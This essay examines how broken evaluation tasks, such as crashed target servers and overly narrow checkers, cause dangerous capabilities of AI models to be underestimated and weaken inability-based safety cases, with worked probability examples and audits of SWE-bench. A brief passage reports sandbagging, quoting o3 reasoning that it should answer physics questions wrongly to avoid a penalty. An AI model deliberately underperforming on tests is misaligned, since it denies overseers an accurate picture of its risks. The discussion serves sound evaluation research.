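# Broken tasks as a source of underestimated dangerous capabilities in AI models

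## Capability tests, risk thresholds and what counts as a broken task

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems, carrying out long projects without supervision, or automating AI research. Government institutes and independent evaluators run similar tests. A model that does well needs stronger safeguards, but if it does badly, its developer may offer the result as evidence of safety, since a model that cannot carry out an attack cannot cause the harm, whatever its users want. This is called an *inability argument*. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for making one about hacking.

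The argument does not hold if nobody could have passed the test. A missing file, a server that never started or a scoring program that rejects correct answers will produce a score of zero whether or not the model has the skill.

### How a test of an agent runs

Most of these tests involve an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools instead of only answering questions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), a typical test of hacking ability, consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security exercises in which the player breaks into a target system and recovers a secret string, the flag. For each challenge, the agent receives a short description and some starter files. It works in a sandbox, an isolated environment, which runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. If a challenge has a target server, the server runs in a separate container that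 the agent can reach only over a network.

In the MOTP challenge, the agent gets the address of a website and a copy of its source code. One file contains a username and password, and another has a programming error that lets a visitor skip the one-time password. An agent that notices both can log in and read the flag. The copy of the code in the sandbox holds only a dummy flag, so the attack has to work against the live server.

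The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the output goes into the model's memory before it writes the next one. The tools, prompts and loop that let a language model act as an agent are its *scaffold*. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. A *checker*, here a program that looks for the correct flag, then awards 1 or 0, and the model's score is the share of challenges it passes.

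Tests of other abilities differ mainly in the checker. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. SWE-bench Verified tests autonomous work. The agent receives a problem reported in a real software project, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited version passes a set of unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour. KernelBench tests AI research by having the agent write kernels, the low-level routines that do an AI model's arithmetic on graphics chips. The checker compares each kernel's output on random inputs with that of a trusted version. Some research tasks have no right answer to compare with, so MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, measures the quality of the agent's work against a baseline.

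### From a low score to a claim of safety

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares safety tests to laboratory experiments. The tests measure performance under particular conditions, and any statement about the underlying ability is an inference.

Developers make that inference when they compare a model with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which their safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area the company tracks. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by, for example, automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI uses automated tests as a proxy for such abilities. For each test, it chooses in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. If the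 model scores below these indicative thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for deeper testing first, and it is meant to consider how sound the tests are.

A broken task lowers a model's score, so a capable model can look weak when that score is compared with a risk threshold, unless someone has checked the tasks. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in use, because scaffolds and prompting techniques keep improving. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but showing that it hasn't requires further evidence.

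Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. OpenAI's score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity, so an inability argument no longer works for that model's cybersecurity risk. OpenAI was by then rewriting its safety framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inability arguments remain in use elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows an early case against the risk of sabotage by AI systems to "rely heavily on capability limitations".

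### What makes a task broken

A *broken task* is a test item with a defect, in the item or its setup, that would make the checker fail even an agent that has the tested capability. A broken task is also *unsolvable* if no permitted action can complete it. A *false rejection* occurs when a checker marks a correct solution as a failure. A *spurious failure* is any failure caused by the task, the checker or the setup rather than by a lack of capability.

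Zhu and colleagues sort such problems by two conditions at the core of their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. *Task validity* requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. *Outcome validity* requires that the checker's verdict match what the agent achieved. Some failures of these conditions make an agent look more capable than it is, because it finds a shortcut or the checker accepts wrong work. Broken tasks fail in the other direction, because a capable agent cannot solve them or the checker rejects correct work. Among ten widely used benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found seven with flaws in task validity and seven with flaws in outcome validity, counting errors in both directions.

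Some defects stop the agent from doing the work. A file, a service or a permission may be missing. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, rate limits on requests prevented agents from finishing. Instructions may be ambiguous or contradictory. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which instructions about when to abstain clashed with the scaffold's prompts and reduced accuracy. The limit on time or computing power may also be too low for any agent to finish.

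A limit that is merely tight is harder to classify. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a small budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) spoils a test of general hacking ability, but is fair if the test is explicitly of one model with one scaffold at that budget. It seems right to treat the test as one of general ability when it supports an inability argument, because real attackers set their own budgets.

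With other defects, the agent can do the work but doesn't get credit for it. The reference answer may be wrong, as some are in BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. The checklist classes this as a task validity problem, though it has the same effect as a bad checker. The checker itself may also be too narrow or faulty, even when the reference answer is right. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for autonomous agents, that led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

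### One challenge, three runs

Suppose an evaluator builds a small CTF around a sailing club's website. The agent receives the site's source code, which includes a settings file containing the key used to sign login cookies. Anyone with the key can forge an administrator's cookie and open the administrator's page, which displays the secret phrase "paper lantern". According to the instructions, the agent must submit the phrase as flag{paper-lantern} and has only one submission. Agents A, B and C have the same model, scaffold and skill, and each gets its own copy of the challenge.

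Agent A's copy of the task works. The agent reads the source code, finds the key, forges the cookie, requests the administrator's page and submits flag{paper-lantern}, and the checker records 1.

In agent B's copy, the target server crashed at startup. Agent B finds the key and forges the same cookie, but its request gets no reply. It checks the address, tries other ports, and retries after waiting. It can run the site from source in its own sandbox and confirm that the forged cookie works there, but that version contains a dummy phrase. Agent B runs out of steps with nothing to submit, and the checker records 0. The task was unsolvable, which is a failure of task validity.

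Agent C has a working server, but the author left the sentence about the format out of its copy of the task. The checker still accepts only flag{paper-lantern}. Agent C reads the phrase on the administrator's page, submits "paper lantern" and gets 0. It broke into the site exactly as agent A did, so this is a false rejection and a failure of outcome validity. The task is broken but still solvable, because an agent that guessed the format would pass, and one that had seen many CTFs might well do so. If the instructions had stated the format, the zero would have been fair. Zhu and colleagues count ignoring a stated format as a true failure.

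Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that these agents had a success rate of one in three, but the *transcripts* (the full records of each agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and results) would show three successful hacks.

### Other reasons for a low score

One way to tell a broken task from other causes of failure is to imagine a different agent attempting the same task. If a more skilled, better equipped or more willing agent would pass, the task is not broken.

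By that standard, a task that is merely hard is not broken, even though a model that fails it also scores zero. The hardest Cybench challenge took human teams 24 hours and 54 minutes to solve, and in the original experiments no agent working without hints solved a challenge that had taken people more than 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues had good grounds to treat those failures as real. They knew that many existing CTFs are impossible to build or solve, so they added a solution script to every task and an automatic probe to confirm that each server was running.

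Unless tasks are checked, hard and broken ones can look the same in benchmark results. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark for agents, and identifies 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed. For 78 of them, the task author's reference solution worked, infrastructure faults were not the main cause of failure, and there was no strict evidence that the checker could be bypassed. Of the other 47, 14 had reference solutions that failed, 8 suffered mainly from infrastructure faults, 4 were passable only by exploiting the checker, and 21 lacked the evidence to decide. A task whose reference solution fails may still be solvable, but its author has not shown that it is. On iron-codex, agents failed 33 times and used a median of 275,373 tokens per failed attempt, while the reference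 solution passed. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before any substantive work. Both tasks appear in the results as 0%. The 78 tasks are only candidates for genuine difficulty, since 53 of them had just one recorded run of the reference solution.

A weak scaffold can also make a capable model fail a sound task. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their standard scaffold with one that offered a fuller terminal or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the same challenges and GPT-4o did worse. Other models could do the task but refuse or stop working on it, and Kirgis and colleagues note that both count as failures in the score. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is rarer and more troubling. Kirgis and colleagues quote a transcript in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would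 bring a penalty, so it should answer incorrectly.

All of these weaken the argument that a model lacks a capability, but they need different remedies. OpenAI's framework prescribes testing with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It addresses sandbagging by prescribing either a test method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. None of these measures would have helped agent B complete its task, because its server was down.

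When a software package is missing, it can be hard to tell whether the task or the scaffold is defective. For example, the attack on the sailing club might need a library for signing cookies that isn't in the sandbox and can't be downloaded because the sandbox has no connection. If the task's author promised the library or used it in the reference solution, the task is defective. If the evaluator moved the task into their own sandbox, which lacks the library, the defect looks like one in the scaffold. In Zhu and colleagues' checklist, specifying package versions is the benchmark's responsibility. Kirgis and colleagues classify missing tools as an "environmental barrier", caused by friction between model, scaffold and environment, and report that supplying the tools frequently improves performance by more than 10%. The distinction matters little for a claim about danger, because an attacker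 could install the package.

A missing tool does not always make a task unsolvable, because a good agent might write the signing routine itself. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that tasks depended on to make the tasks infeasible. All eight models still passed some of them, from 223 instances for GPT-5.5 to 678 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The small model is unlikely to be the most resourceful, so some of those passes probably reflect lenient checking. The paper also reports signs that existing benchmarks may overestimate capability.

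An unsolvable task can only lower a model's score, which makes the model look less dangerous than it is. If 4 out of 40 tasks are unsolvable, no model that follows the rules can score above 90%. A pass on one of the 4 would itself be a warning, because, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out, success on a task without a valid solution must come from an unintended shortcut. Other defects, such as a lax checker or a leaked answer, can raise the score by giving credit for skill that the model lacks. A benchmark with both kinds of defect can therefore overstate or understate a model's overall capability.

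## How broken tasks weaken the argument that a model lacks a capability

How much a broken task matters depends on what people conclude from the failure. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous relies on four premises:

1. The harm requires a certain capability, C.
2. The test tasks stand in for C, because they call for the same skills.
3. A model with C would pass the tasks.
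4. This model did not pass them.

If all four premises are true, the model lacks C and cannot cause the harm. But when the tasks are broken, the premise that a model with C would pass them is false, even if the tasks were designed to test the right skills and the model did fail them.

### The premises in practice

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI and sets out a standard form for the inability argument, which holds that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause a catastrophe. It then designs *proxy tasks*, safe substitutes chosen so that a model that can't do them can't carry out the dangerous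 plans either. For example, the model might have to identify authentication flaws from information it is given, instead of breaking into an AI lab's servers. The developer must show that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training on examples of people doing them), and that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. The developer must also show that the model won't become able to do the tasks while in use, and that the red team can compete with real attackers in finding dangerous plans.

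Clymer and colleagues give four examples of how fine-tuning might fail to bring out an ability. The model may have its own way of doing the task that differs from the training examples, the training may fail for technical reasons, the training examples may be too few or too similar, or an advanced model may resist the training. All four are problems with the model or its training, so they don't include tasks that nobody could pass. Their method might still catch some broken tasks by accident, because red teamers who try to record themselves solving a task will notice if a file is missing.

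*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalises a related limit. A model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, so anyone who infers inability from behaviour alone must assume that the model is cooperating. They must also assume that the tasks work, because on a broken task even a capable model that is trying its best behaves like one without the skill.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) makes an argument of this kind. OpenAI analysed past cyber incidents that had done severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale the damage or avoid detection. It matched these skills to three benchmarks: a set of CTFs; CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can consistently exploit real flaws in web applications; and Cyber Range, which simulates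 an attack on a whole network. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex, its most capable model for hacking at that point, did not reach the High threshold. The study of past incidents supports the premise about what the harm requires, and the benchmarks supply the tasks and scores. OpenAI gives less attention to the premise that a capable model would pass. The limitations it lists for the CTFs and CVE-Bench concern what they leave out, such as realistic campaigns and flaws outside web applications.

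In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic calls a group of challenges that involve breaking into insecure software on a remote server "effective rule-out evaluations", because a model without the necessary skills is unlikely to run attacks by itself or be much help to experts. This reasoning supports the claim that the harm requires those skills, but failing the challenges rules out danger only if a model with the skills would have passed. The card describes nine challenges of this type but reports a score out of seven, so a single broken challenge would account for a seventh of the evidence.

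### What the safety-case templates check

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans and colleagues (2024), breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into claims specific enough to support with evidence. It first separates conventional attacks from novel ones, which nobody can test for in advance and which the developer has to watch for after release. For conventional attacks, the developer describes scenarios, such as a person with some technical background but no security training who uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Two sets of CTFs represent that scenario, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The most specific claim is that the model scored no better on these CTFs than a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

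To infer the model's ability from that score, the developer has to claim that the tasks and score thresholds were adequate, that the evaluators made no material errors, and that they drew out the model's full ability. The template lists two ways the last claim could fail, which are that evaluators don't try hard enough or that the model deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues assume, without evidence, that no other important way exists, but a crashed server fits neither description.

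Several parts of the template could still catch a broken task. Goemans and colleagues recommend independent review of the transcripts, and their glossary includes a "QA review", in which someone with experience building tasks checks the evaluation and fixes any problems. They also tell evaluators to keep revising prompts and scaffolds until they see no more spurious failures. However, evaluators make these revisions on a development set, so this step does not show that the tasks used for the final score work. The template also has no separate claim that a capable agent could pass each task, so a developer could complete the template without checking this.

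Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are all-or-nothing and suggest attaching probabilities to them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) takes up the suggestion using Assurance 2.0, a general method for building and challenging safety cases. It applies the method to a fragment of the template with seven components, about detecting and stopping novel attacks. If the components are independent and all of them must hold, their probabilities multiply. To be 95% confident in the whole, an evaluator needs to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. By the same arithmetic, if an evaluator is only 90% sure that the tasks work, and an inability argument depends on it, confidence in the argument cannot exceed 90%.

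Barrett and colleagues treat the claim about the model's score as certain once the result is in, which is fair because the score is a matter of record. Broken tasks weaken the next inference, from the score to the model's ability. The paper's checklist of *defeaters*, doubts that could overturn part of a safety case, includes biased reasoning, unknown attackers and test methods that have missed abilities elsewhere, but not faulty tasks. Adding them would matter because, in Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported if investigators can neither confirm nor refute a doubt about it. Every claim above it then counts as unsupported too, including the conclusion that the system is safe.

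Researchers present these templates as starting points. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simpler inability argument, in which the developer gives evidence that the model does not cross a series of capability red lines. The paper does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

### How broken tasks limit the score

The calculations below are illustrations that use invented defect and pass rates. Their results hold only under the assumptions stated with them.

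Suppose that a share *b* of the tasks in a suite always fails, whatever the agent does, and that a model passes a share *p* of the rest. Its observed score *s* is then

s = (1 − b)p

Even a perfect model, with *p* equal to 1, cannot score above 1 − *b*. If 20% of the tasks are broken, the maximum score is 80%, so a developer who planned to investigate any model that scored at least 85% would never investigate one, however capable models became.

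Below that ceiling, the harm depends on how well the model does. The share of all failures that come from broken tasks is

b / (1 − s)

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, and 10 are broken so that no model can pass them. A model that scores 50% has 50 failures, 20% of which come from broken tasks. A model that scores 85% has 15 failures, 67% of which come from broken tasks. The share rises because the better model has fewer genuine failures, while the number of broken tasks stays the same. A suite that was reasonably accurate for last year's models can therefore mislead people about this year's. Dividing the score by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the fraction of broken tasks, gives the model's success rate on the working tasks, which is 56% for the weaker model and 94% for the stronger one. If the risk threshold were 90%, the stronger model would appear to be below it when it was really above.

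The problem is worst for claims about very high reliability. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates models' *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is estimated to complete half the time. A METR researcher explained in early 2026 that nobody can yet measure a 99% time horizon, because a few broken or unfair tasks might cap scores at 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would then come out as zero.

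The effect of broken tasks also depends on how the threshold is set. Goemans and colleagues would ideally set it by having people of known skill attempt the same tasks. If those people use the same servers and checker as the model, broken tasks lower their scores in the same proportion, and the comparison between person and model remains valid. The template also allows experts to estimate how well such people would do. An expert who assumes that all the tasks work will set the threshold too high if some are broken.

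### When a model passes nothing

Even when none of the tasks in a suite are broken, a score of zero leaves some doubt about whether a model lacks a capability. A model that passes a share *q* of tasks of a certain kind will fail 20 of them in a row with probability (1 − *q*)²⁰. The usual 95% upper bound on *q* is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is 13.9%.

If 8 of the 20 tasks were unsolvable, the model has failed only 12 solvable tasks, and the upper bound rises from 13.9% to 22.1%. This difference matters because an attacker can try more than one target. With ten separate targets, an attacker with a 13.9% chance against each has a 78% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 92% if the chance against each is 22.1%.

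Running a task many times guards well against bad luck, but it doesn't help if the task is broken. Anthropic's card reports results over 30 attempts per challenge. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 96% chance of passing a working challenge at least once in 30 attempts, but it will fail all 30 if the challenge is unsolvable. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found 18 infrastructure failures on one Terminal-Bench task, and the repeated failures provided no more information about capability than the first.

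Repeated attempts can even make the problem worse if someone counts each one as separate evidence. Twenty tasks with 30 attempts each produce 600 failures, for which the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.5%. But the attempts are not independent, because all 30 at one task share its difficulty and its defects. The evaluator still has evidence from only 20 tasks, or from 12 if 8 are broken.

Repeated runs help when a fault is intermittent. If a server randomly fails to start in 30% of runs, the chance that it fails five times in a row is about 0.2%. It is therefore useful to know whether a defect is part of the task or occurs at random in some runs.

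### How much one failure should change someone's mind

A failure is evidence that a model lacks a capability to the extent that an incapable model is more likely to fail than a capable one. Suppose a capable model fails a working task 20% of the time, and an incapable model fails it 90% of the time. If every task works, a failure multiplies the *odds of capability* (the probability that the model is capable divided by the probability that it isn't) by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

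If a share *b* of the tasks is broken and nobody knows which, both kinds of model fail more often, and a failure multiplies the odds by

(b + 0.2(1 − b)) / (b + 0.9(1 − b))

One failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.47 if 30% of tasks are broken, and by 0.71 if 60% are. Starting from even odds, one failure would lower the chance that the model is capable to 18% if all the tasks work, 32% if 30% are broken and 41% if 60% are broken. If all the tasks were broken, the multiplier would be 1 and a failure would not change the odds.

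Unlike a failure, a pass is equally strong evidence whatever the share of broken tasks. A capable model is eight times as likely as an incapable one to pass a working task, and neither can pass a broken task, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 8, assuming that no model gets credit for wrong work. A suite with many broken tasks can therefore provide good evidence that one model is dangerous but poor evidence that another is safe.

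If defects occur independently across tasks, adding more tasks can make up for the weaker evidence from each one. Five failures in a row favour inability by about 1,800 to 1 if every task works, by 42 to 1 if each task has a 30% chance of being broken, and by less than 6 to 1 if that chance is 60%. Even at 60%, the ratio keeps growing with each further failure.

### Faults that affect a whole suite

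Some faults make every task fail at once. For example, the scaffold may be unable to reach the network, or the checker may compare every answer with an out-of-date list of flags. Adding more tasks to the suite doesn't help, because the new tasks fail too.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single fault makes every task in a suite impossible to pass. A capable model will then fail the whole suite at least 5% of the time. Since an incapable model can fail it at most 100% of the time, a complete failure is at most 20 times as likely for an incapable model as for a capable one, however many tasks the suite contains. An official who started out 80% sure that a model was capable would still have to put the chance at at least about 17% after a complete failure.

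With the pass rates used above, the evidence for inability never reaches 20 to 1. The table shows how strong this evidence is after a run of failures with no passes.

| Failures in a row | All tasks work | Each task has a 30% chance of being broken | 5% chance that the whole suite is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 410 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.4 million to 1 | 1,800 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
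| 20 | 12 trillion to 1 | 3.2 million to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

In the last column, the evidence that the model lacks the capability is strongest after four failures and then weakens. Even an incapable model should pass one working task in ten, so it has only a 12% chance of failing 20 in a row. A long run of failures therefore makes a broken suite a more likely explanation. For someone who began at even odds on whether the model has the capability, 20 straight failures raise the probability of a broken suite from 5% to 46%. If an incapable model could never pass a working task, the evidence would keep strengthening towards 20 to 1.

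Gunn and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They assumed, partly from experiments, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%, and beyond a certain point each further witness lowers it. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in ancient Jewish law that a defendant went free if all the judges condemned them.

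A model that fails nearly every task gives better evidence of inability than one that fails them all, because a single pass shows that the suite is not completely broken. On the assumptions in the table's last column, one pass in ten tasks favours inability by more than 90,000 to 1, compared with 7.6 to 1 for no passes.

Nobody should take the figure of 90,000 literally, though, since it depends on the assumptions being exactly right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. An estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of an event *X*, given an argument that is either sound (*A*) or not (¬*A*), is

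P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the overall chance is about one in a million.

The formula also applies to a capability test. Suppose that, after seeing the results, an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has the capability if the test suite was sound, and a 5% chance that the suite was faulty. If it was faulty, the results are uninformative and the chance that the model has the capability is 50%. The overall probability is then about 3.5%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the possibility of a faulty suite. The evaluator would gain more by checking the suite than by adding tasks to it.

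### Attacks with many steps

The newest hacking tests simulate whole attacks, in which each step depends on the one before. "The Last Ones", a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a corporate network. TechInformed describes the steps as checkpoints along a largely sequential path through about 20 machines.

In a chain like that, one broken step blocks all the later ones, so nobody can finish. If each step independently has a 2% chance of being broken, a chain of ten steps has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% chance of containing at least one broken step, and a chain of 32 steps has a 48% chance. The same defect rate would hardly matter in a set of separate tasks, where a broken task doesn't block the others.

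A complete run removes most of that worry. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Later failures on the same range are therefore better evidence that a model lacks the capability, provided that the setup hasn't changed. The Institute also counts the steps each model completes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so the range is informative even about a model that never finishes. If the chain were broken, the count would at least record the steps the model completed before the break.

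Even a step that works properly can stop an evaluator from learning about later ones if the model fails it. The Institute's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview could not finish it, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the Institute warned that the result does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. No model can get past a broken step, so the test gives no evidence about any skill that comes after it. To test one of those skills, an evaluator can start the agent further along the chain.

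### When defects do little harm

A few broken tasks won't change the verdict on a model that is far below the threshold. If the threshold is a success rate *T* on working tasks and the model's observed score is *s*, the model could really be at the threshold only if the share of broken tasks were at least

1 − s/T

A model that scores 5% against a threshold of 50% would reach the threshold on the working tasks only if 90% of the suite were broken. A model that scores 45% would reach it if 10% were broken. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a "margin of safety" mainly because better scaffolds might make a released model more capable, but the margin also protects against broken tasks. They suggest measuring it by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even those is probably far from being able to do the dangerous task, though a fault that affected the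 whole suite would make it fail the easier versions too.

A score of zero is an exception. The formula gives 100%, which seems to be the widest possible margin, but a suite whose tasks are all broken would also produce a score of zero. A score of 5% on the same tasks would be more reassuring.

Developers sometimes build in a safety margin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes choosing test results that should warn the developer while the model is still a certain number of months or amount of computing power away from the threshold. If broken tasks put the score that triggers the warning out of reach, the warning will never come and the margin will offer no protection.

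Margins also shrink quickly. When OpenAI judged in December 2025 that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High in cybersecurity, it expected its models to cross that threshold soon. By March 2026, it had released a general-purpose model with the safeguards for High capability, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The last inability argument before a threshold has the smallest margin. It usually concerns the model with the highest score, and broken tasks make up the largest share of that model's failures.

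Broken tasks distort comparisons between models less than they distort absolute scores. If two models take the same tasks, broken ones included, both scores shrink by the same factor, so a model that passes twice as many working tasks as its predecessor still scores twice as high. The METR researcher makes a similar point about time horizons, where the uncertainty is somewhat smaller for comparisons between models than for any one model's value. But comparisons become misleading near the ceiling. Suppose that 10% of tasks are broken, and that the old model fails 10% of the working tasks while the new one fails 1%. The new model is ten times as reliable, but the recorded failure rate only falls from 19% to 11%. A comparison also can't establish safety by itself. A developer who argues that a new model is safe because it is no stronger than the last one needs evidence other than low scores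 on the same broken tasks that the last one was safe.

Independent suites help most with faults shared by all the tasks in a suite. Ord and colleagues observe that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed. If each of two suites has a 5% chance of being completely broken and the faults are unrelated, the chance that both are broken is 0.25%. The maximum strength of the evidence that a model lacks the capability, if it fails both suites, then rises from 20:1 to 400:1.

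OpenAI's three-skill argument can be stronger when a model fails more than one benchmark. If severe harm requires all three skills, a model that lacks any one of them is safe in this respect. A model that fails all three benchmarks is therefore dangerous only if all three results are misleading. If it passes two, the argument depends entirely on the third result, and so on whether that benchmark's tasks work.

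The suites must be independent in practice, because benchmarks that run through the same scaffold and sandbox can all fail for the same reason. If there is a 2% chance that a fault in this shared setup would make a capable model fail every suite, the evidence for inability cannot exceed 50 to 1, however many suites an evaluator adds.

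## Expert audits of the tasks that models fail

How much broken tasks matter depends on how common they are, and finding that out usually requires inspecting the tasks one by one. OpenAI has done this three times for software engineering benchmarks, and each time it found enough defects to change which benchmark it used or recommended.

### Cleaning up SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from reported problems that developers fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent can't see the unit tests. Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, and the rest check that nothing else has stopped working. The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different but equally correct fix may fail.

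In 2024, SWE-bench counted towards the Medium risk level for autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), some of the benchmark's tasks were hard or impossible to solve, so it systematically understated how well models could do software engineering on their own. One task was based on a report that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, the agent's code had to warn that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

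OpenAI worked with 93 developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. Three developers then separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure or reported another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

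Letting any single reviewer reject a task makes the share of defective tasks look larger than it is. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 10% of sound tasks, three independent reviewers would together remove 27% of them. OpenAI acknowledges that it probably removed too many tasks.

The change in scores supports the same conclusion. With the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the cleaned one. If all the removed tasks had been impossible and the 500 were typical of those that remained, its score should have risen to about 50%. The smaller rise implies that GPT-4o passed about 8% of the removed tasks, so at least some of them were passable. The cleaned set also had a larger share of easy tasks, which accounts for part of the increase, but OpenAI found that scores rose within difficulty levels too.

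### The defects that remained

Progress on SWE-bench Verified later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI counted defects that made a task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

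The engineers found such defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't specify. OpenAI calls these tests "narrow". One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that used another name would crash the tests.

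Another 18.8% (26 tasks) had "wide" tests, which checked for features the description had not asked for. Such tests also reject correct work. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The task described only one of the problems, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the one described and still failed. The remaining 5.1% (7 tasks) had other defects.

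These tasks had passed the 2024 review, even though a single objection was enough to remove a task. The developers who did that review were not necessarily experts in the projects, although OpenAI gave them time to study the code. The 2026 audit concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing, which can be a sign that a task is broken. Its engineers may also have applied a stricter standard.

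If all 82 tasks are impossible and the other 418 work, no model can score above 83.6%. A model that scored 80.9% would have failed about 95 tasks, and the 82 impossible tasks would account for 86% of those failures.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

Later models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scored above 83.6%, so at least some of the 82 tasks can be passed. A score of 90%, for example, requires passing at least 32 of them. The models may have seen the answers or guessed what the tests required, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

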